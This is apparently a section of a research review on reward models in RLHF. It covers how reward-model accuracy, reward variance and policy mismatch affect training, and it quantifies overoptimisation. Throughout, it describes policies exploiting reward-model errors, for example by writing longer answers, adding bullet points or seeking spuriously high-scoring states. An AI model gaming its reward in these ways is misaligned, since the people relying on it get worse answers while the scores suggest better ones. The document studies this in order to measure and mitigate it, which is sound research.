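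The correlations come from only ten reward models, so they are less certain than 90 combinations might suggest. When Wen and colleagues tested different KL penalties, they reported the setting without a penalty again, and the rank correlation for PPO was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. The ten reward models were also unusually alike. In another test, with best-of-N, accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for those trained on the same data from different base models.

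### Which comparisons to put in the test

Wen and colleagues then looked for test pairs that would predict better. They sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built tests from pairs at different ranks. The most useful tests compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a top answer with a middling one for PPO.

Yano and colleagues argue that PPO pushes a policy further, until it writes answers near the top of the range, where the reward model must distinguish good answers from very good ones. This explanation fits PPO well but is less convincing for best-of-N. With 1,280 samples, best-of-N also returns an answer from the extreme top of the proxy's ranking, so their argument implies that the highest scores should matter most there.

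*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the finding about reinforcement learning. It measured how often rubric-based rewards agreed with a stronger judge, separately for pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66% of the weak pairs but 40% of the strong ones. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of excellent answers raised these figures to 69% and 49%, and the policies improved along with the accuracy on strong pairs. A test made mostly of easy comparisons would have shown little of that gain in accuracy.

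Adding more answers per prompt also helps a little. Moving from two answers to five raised the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was usually better than having more prompts. But more answers per prompt require more comparisons, since five answers form ten pairs. When they fixed the number of comparisons and let the simulated annotator make mistakes, the benefit for best-of-N shrank quickly as answers were added, and PPO showed no significant benefit.

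Measures that account for the size of score gaps did not do clearly better. One of them, calibration error, measures whether a reward model is right 88% of the time when its score gap implies 88% confidence under the Bradley–Terry model. Its rank correlation with policy quality was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

### Whether moderate accuracy is better than high accuracy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones, because highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

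"The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF" used PPO to train three T5 models, the largest with under a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these reward models for different numbers of steps varied their accuracy from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Three other reward models then scored the trained policies. On all three qualities, and for all three sizes of policy, the best result came from a reward model of middling accuracy.

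One weakness of this design is that the judges were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, barely above the best reward models used in training. A policy that scores well with such a judge may not be better by human standards. The judges' errors don't account for the result, though, because any errors they shared with the most accurate reward models should have given those reward models an advantage.

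The way the researchers picked winners matters more. They looked for the best policy across many reward models and stages of training. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate reward model in a set of ten would produce the best policy one time in ten. Chance alone would therefore usually put the winner somewhere in the middle of the accuracy ranking. To show that high accuracy does harm, the researchers would need to find that the average result over repeated runs falls as accuracy rises.

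Other things changed along with accuracy. A reward model trained for longer may spread its scores more widely and so push the policy harder. Chen and colleagues stopped a run whenever its KL divergence passed a threshold, so the policies they compared may have had different amounts of training. Their explanation doesn't follow a consistent pattern either. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the winning one gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness.

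The experiment and Wen and colleagues' results both support a weaker claim, that the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best policy. That doesn't give developers a reason to prefer a less accurate one. A better test would train several policies on each reward model, compare them at equal KL divergence and have people judge the answers. It would also need some highly accurate reward models, since the best one in this study still got almost a quarter of its judgements wrong.

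### Benchmarks checked against human votes

Only one of these studies, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used people to judge the trained policies. It introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. Part of the benchmark is 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rest is 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one model.

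To find out which benchmark scores mattered, the researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and another became the rejected one. Each copy was then trained on one reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour chosen answers without generating new ones during training. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

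The best and worst copies finished 44 points apart on the site's Elo-style scale, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Five of the nine copies scored above the original model, and the other four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. The largest reward model by far, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these results better than any other type of measure. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models in their data, and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained copies. Training uses the reward model's scores for single answers, and a reward model can get many of these wrong while still ranking 20 language models well by being right about each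 one on average.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the human results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. Among the checkable tasks, mathematics was the best predictor. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the human results for these leading reward models.

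The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77, but nine reward models are too few to establish it precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results inflates the figure. DPO also limits how far a policy can exploit its reward model, because it never searches for new high-scoring answers. The researchers warn that other measures may matter more with PPO. On the coding tasks, where Gui and colleagues later found all their failures, many of the paper's reward models already picked worse answers as the number of samples grew.

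The benchmark also had the advantage of closely matching the task. Most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, as did the test pairs and the final votes. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that this match matters a great deal. It compared 17 policies, each trained with a different reward model. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness, the quality under test, accounted for more than 60%.

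Evidence for other specialised benchmarks is weaker. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, hardly more than the 0.63 for the general-purpose RewardBench 2. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, say that their test of individual users' preferences "strongly correlates" with policy quality. Its rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than the two rival benchmarks' correlations, but the study used only six reward models, and with so few a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

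### Looking beyond the verdict

Generative reward models give reasons for their choices, and those reasons can be tested too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy with two such models, whose accuracies on one benchmark were 74.1% and 74.7%. The policy kept improving when trained with the less accurate model. With the more accurate one, the reward also rose, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding and conversation collapsed.

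The researchers had another language model compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. The first judge gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct choices, and the second for 59%. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points.

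Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a choice as correct only if the reasons are also sound. Across seven judges, this stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Most of the difference comes from the one policy that collapsed. Without it, the figures in their tables give correlations of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for accuracy. Checking the reasons may help warn of collapse, but there is little evidence that it ranks ordinary judges better.

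Shang and colleagues modify accuracy in another way, based on which mistakes can affect training. Reinforcement learning generally makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 2, and the reward model gives the better of two answers 1 and the worse one 1.5. Accuracy counts this as an error, but both scores are below average, so training discourages both answers. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not count such mistakes as errors. They also prove that some errors help training. A policy can stall for a long time on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, and an undeservedly low score for that answer helps the policy move past it.

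They tested the idea with 13 reward models and four policies with one to three billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version had a correlation above 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative. Wen and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.64 for PPO, probably because their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, while these 13 also differed in many other ways.

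## Why the best reward model depends on the policy it trains

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability based on how far its score is from the policy's average. If the answers a policy usually produces all score about the same, training barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, which depends on both the policy and the reward model.

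### Reward variance

For a given prompt x, reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²,

where the answers y come from the policy and r̄(x) is their mean score. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled independently. Unlike accuracy, variance depends on how large the gaps are, and also on how often the policy writes the answers concerned.

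Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, from A (the best) to D (the worst). The policy gives B and C 49% of the time each, and A and D 1% of the time each. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.265 |
| Bunched | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.020 |

Both models are 100% accurate, and their scores cover the same range. But the bunched model assigns nearly equal scores to the two answers that this policy almost always gives. For a policy that gives A and D 49% of the time each, the variances would be 0.985 and 0.980, and the two reward models would be almost interchangeable.

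Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

### Why low variance slows training

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each answer, with higher numbers making answers more likely. Training changes each number at a rate of

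probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

For answer B, this is 0.49 × 0.5, or 0.245, with the spread-out model and 0.0049 with the bunched model, 50 times weaker. For answer A, it is only 0.01 with either model, because the policy so rarely writes A.

Razin and colleagues prove a related result for policies that write an answer token by token, as language models do. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

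constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts. The result holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof also has to rule out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration. It does so by showing that low variance limits how quickly the gradient, the signal that training follows, can grow.

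This is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The constant is also tiny, because its denominator includes eight times the square of the maximum answer length, which is two million for answers of 500 tokens. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how long a real training run will take, and only experiments can show whether variance matters in practice.

A further theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can train it quickly. The slow model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The fast model works only if the policy already gives the good answer reasonably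 often, because the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to that answer's probability. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is a disadvantage.

None of this applies to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N answers, however small the gaps between their scores, so no other reward model can do better. The spread-out and bunched models would give identical results.

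### An experiment with six reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. They built five proxy reward models from different mixtures of preference pairs, all labelled by the gold model. Some pairs were on-policy, meaning that Pythia had written both answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller gaps between scores.

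Using only on-policy pairs instead of none doubled the reward variance, from 0.31 to 0.63. It raised accuracy on Pythia's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers from 76.2% to 63.0%. A benchmark made of other models' answers would therefore have given the highest score to the reward model that was worst at judging Pythia's answers.

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked better than training directly on the gold reward, which had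 a variance of only 0.26.

These correlations come from six reward models, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. It is also unclear from the five ordinary proxies whether variance or accuracy was responsible, because the two rose together, with a correlation above 0.99 on Pythia's answers in the published figures. The negative correlation for accuracy on Pythia's answers comes from the sixth model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The best evidence for a separate effect of variance is that this model and the gold reward, both perfectly accurate, started more slowly than proxies with larger gaps.

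The early lead didn't last with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell when the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also generally reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. A high-variance reward model may therefore suit a short run, but accuracy matters more in a long one.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but in preliminary experiments it didn't change the pattern. Training estimates its gradient from a sample of answers, and when the variance is low, noise can dominate that estimate. Scaling up the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more answers per prompt, or training the reward model to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers.

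### Different policies, different reward models

If a reward model scores only one kind of good answer highly, a policy that almost never writes such answers gets almost no signal from it. Razin and colleagues use this to construct two reward models and two groups of policies that all start with the same gold reward. Each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

In experiments that trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the gold reward.

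The starting policy also affects how much harm an error does. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training for a limited time. This is compatible with the earlier example, in which a one-in-a-million harmful answer becomes almost certain, because that example describes the end point of training. At the start, the rate of change for the harmful answer is proportional to its tiny probability, so reaching the end point could take a very long time. However, the initial probability required for the guarantee shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

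The best choice of verifiable reward also depends on the policy. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two formatting constraints, giving either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with half points, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both schemes tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the starting rates differed widely but only half points worked.

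### RewardBench 2 and the plateau in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicts results for best-of-N and for PPO. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four.

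For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model's average result across seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. Even this relationship depended on the policy. When the researchers used stronger models to generate the answers, so many of the 16 were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less.

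For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model once with each of 17 reward models and averaged each run's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy and its training prompts. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their figures can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
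|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor result. But among the nine well-matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no clear difference to the result after PPO. The correlation between benchmark score and result for these nine was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, which was built on Llama, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

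The Llama-based models were closely related to the policy, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. In a comparison that isolates this difference, two Tulu-based reward models and one Llama-based one learned from the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. PPO reached 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based models, but 56.4 with the Llama-based one.

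The Llama-based model was no worse than the other two at ranking the starting policy's answers, at least on the test questions. In best-of-16, which drew its answers from that policy, it scored 54.7, against 53.6 and 53.0. That leaves at least two possible explanations. The Llama-based model may have spaced its scores badly for this policy, as the theory of reward variance suggests, or it may have misjudged the new kinds of answer the policy learned to write. The benchmark and best-of-N results can't distinguish between these.

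Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, or from related models. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. This shows that a reward model's origin affects its rankings, but it doesn't explain why a mismatch between the reward model and the policy hurts PPO.

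The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. This means using the same training data and settings but starting from a model in the policy's own family. The evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, all with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The drop persisted when the researchers tried a weaker KL penalty.

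*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an earlier version of the NVIDIA recipe described above, also found that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench didn't always produce better policies. It compared reward models of different sizes on one seven-billion-parameter policy. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one the length stayed much more stable. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference to coding.

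### Reward models that cannot train a new policy

A reward model can also become too closely fitted to the policy it was developed with. Christiano and colleagues trained their robots and the reward function together, using people's comparisons of the current policy's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a good final policy means that the final reward function describes the task. They froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

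They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated the comparisons from the task's true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. More training made the original policy better but new policies worse. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

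The likely cause is the mix of clips in the reward model's training data. In an example with eight million training steps, nearly all the comparisons involved clips of a robot that already ran well, while with one million steps they covered bad, middling and good running. A reward model trained almost entirely on good running may be unable to score an untrained robot's flailing usefully, or to reward the movements that improve on it. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the effect of extra training didn't appear in their simpler grid-like environment.

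The reward networks had a different fault in that environment. The task was to stay in one of two rooms, and the original policy rarely left it, so the data included little from the other room. Single reward networks sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new policies sought out these places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced the accidental peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only that policy would have missed the problem.

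*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with a method that uses feedback to correct an existing proxy reward. New policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair, so the repaired reward was reliable only for about as much optimisation as the repair had involved.

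A language model starts RLHF already able to write sensible answers, so it is unlikely to fail the way an untrained robot does. But the coverage problem still applies if a developer trains a reward model on a strong policy's answers and later uses it to train a weaker policy, or one that writes differently.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

Even a reward model that suits the starting policy may not suit the policy later in training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels of the original kind don't solve this. A network that can't reproduce human judgement on every answer learns the best compromise for the answers in its training data. When those answers come from the starting policy, the compromise is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers, even with unlimited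 data.

The direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, but that is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels instead, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy π is more likely to produce than the starting policy π₀:

weight = [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)].

If the policy is now four times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts double. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy rather than from the original one.

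A one-billion-parameter policy trained to summarise text with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a gold reward model. With the new method, it beat them 73.6% of the time after three rounds. Much of the gain seems to come from the changed penalty. In a separate single run, PPO scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights used in training differed little from one another, because the raw weights vary so widely that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a million-fold weight into about 1.014. Some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a newly trained reward model whose errors the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit.

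Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model on new answers without new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a component that predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. SAVE treats answers that score clearly above this average as positive examples and those clearly below it as negative ones, and it leaves out answers near the average until later in training. The reward model then learns to separate the two groups further.

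This is circular because the reward model supplies its own labels, and the simpler versions did not work well. Pairing each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring answers raised average accuracy on six benchmarks only from 76.0% to 76.1%. Using the mean score of the sampled answers as the dividing line, instead of a learned prediction, lowered it to 68.6%. The full method reached 77.3%, compared with 76.4% for further training on existing preference data. Pushing above-average and below-average answers apart should also increase reward variance, which could speed up training even if the ranking didn't improve. We can't separate these two effects using the accuracy figures.

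*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a four-billion-parameter policy, this method raised the win rate on one chat benchmark from 51.7% to 52.0%, while SAVE raised it to 53.3%.

The refreshed reward model from SAVE also passed a version of McKinney and colleagues' test. When Wang and colleagues used it to train a new copy of the policy, the copy's win rate reached 54.2%, higher than that of the policy trained alongside the reward model. On a harder benchmark, training with the original reward model had lowered the policy's win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while training with the refreshed one raised it to 33.9%. The new copy began as a capable chat model, so this was an easier test than training a robot from scratch.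 Another language model judged the answers, and the policies had only three to four billion parameters.

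## How far a policy can be optimised before real quality falls

Training a policy on a reward model usually improves its answers at first, but with enough training the gold reward falls. This overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. When the fall begins depends on the reward model's errors, how much preference data it was trained on and how hard the developers optimise the policy.

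### Why high scores select for errors

Any proxy score is the gold reward plus an error, so choosing answers by score also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose half of all answers are worth 1 and the rest 0, and the reward model mistakenly adds 1 to a random half of them. The average answer is then worth 0.5 but scores 1. Only a good answer that is also overrated scores 2. Choosing one raises the score by 1 above the average, but half of that increase is error and only 0.5 is real improvement.

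Gao and colleagues prove a general version for a gold reward and an error that are independent and normally distributed. The real share of any rise in the score is

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can favour overrated answers much more strongly, because the ideal policy weights answers exponentially by score. With a penalty weight of 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by e^5, or about 148. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exponential term determines how much gold reward the policy loses by training on the proxy. The loss can therefore grow quickly as developers relax the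 penalty.

Independent normal errors waste some of the optimisation, but they can't explain overoptimisation, because under Gao and colleagues' formula the gold reward always rises with the score. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as scores rise. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If the longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where length helps, and the score keeps rising as the answers get worse.

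One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a passage about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a remark about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

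### Two curves for the gold reward

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure the gold reward R in standard deviations above that policy's average. Their curves are

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward would rise if the errors didn't worsen, and β describes how fast worsening errors reduce that gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

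Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that when scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average score at a given KL divergence is σ√(2·KL). This explains the square root in that case, and it means that doubling this maximum gain takes four times the divergence.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the peak heights.

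| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-N peaks at 1 when d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), which takes about 147 samples. With 60,000 samples, d rises to 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 0.66, losing about a third of the gain. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 (20 nats), and the policy would return to its starting quality at 148 nats.

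Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They selected the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the sizes, so size mattered only through β. A small change in β can still move the peak a long way, because the divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 nats and the best gold reward from 1.79 to 2.24.

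More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the old ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 reached only 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 reached 0.655. Above the threshold, Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β changed with the amount of data.

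A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion but gained less from being optimised against the reward model. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about as large. The comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Training with a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given divergence, but did not improve its gold reward. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

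KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Changes in a policy's wording can add to the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at each divergence, for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to this limit throughout, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short. At the highest divergences, however, best-of-N needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt to approach the limit, which is too many for everyday use. When Gao and colleagues instead compared best-of-N and PPO at equal proxy reward, the two looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward.

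The reinforcement learning curve also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers split training into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the example with β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It can't hold for very large k, because each round would then cover a short distance, where the curve breaks down.

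### How much gain the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing rule for data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Their model is a simple selection problem. There is a large collection of possible answers, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is suitable. The starting policy picks among these without regard to reward. The trained policy can use M comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed K on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain is at most

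σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives a separate limit from each budget. For the divergence budget, the starting point is that the old policy's choices have nothing to do with the rewards, so the rewards it earns follow the original distribution. A standard inequality then limits how far a change of K nats can move their average. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where its two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most 2σ when K is 2 nats and 4σ when K is 8 nats.

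A data budget of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can't do better than to pick the best suitable answer in the data, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The expected maximum of n independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above their mean. Counting an answer outside the data, with its average reward, as one more option limits the expected gain over the mean to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies.

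Developers can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit, when both budgets are large, by ranking a set of answers and picking the best suitable one. With M comparisons, they can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them all. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers. The factor is about √2 because log √M is half of log M. The result also holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

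In this model, the divergence budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation with no further gain. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't predict the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A four-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. They increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. They repeated the analysis by reweighting the same answers to approximate an ideal policy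 trained with a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation among ten reward models (R² = 0.992). Across the ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992, with only one value below 0.95. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest proxy.

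The experiment gives convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very fast, but much weaker evidence for the square root itself. Plain log M had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the proposed rule when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole experiment, and a square root is almost a straight line over so short a range. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favour the square root.

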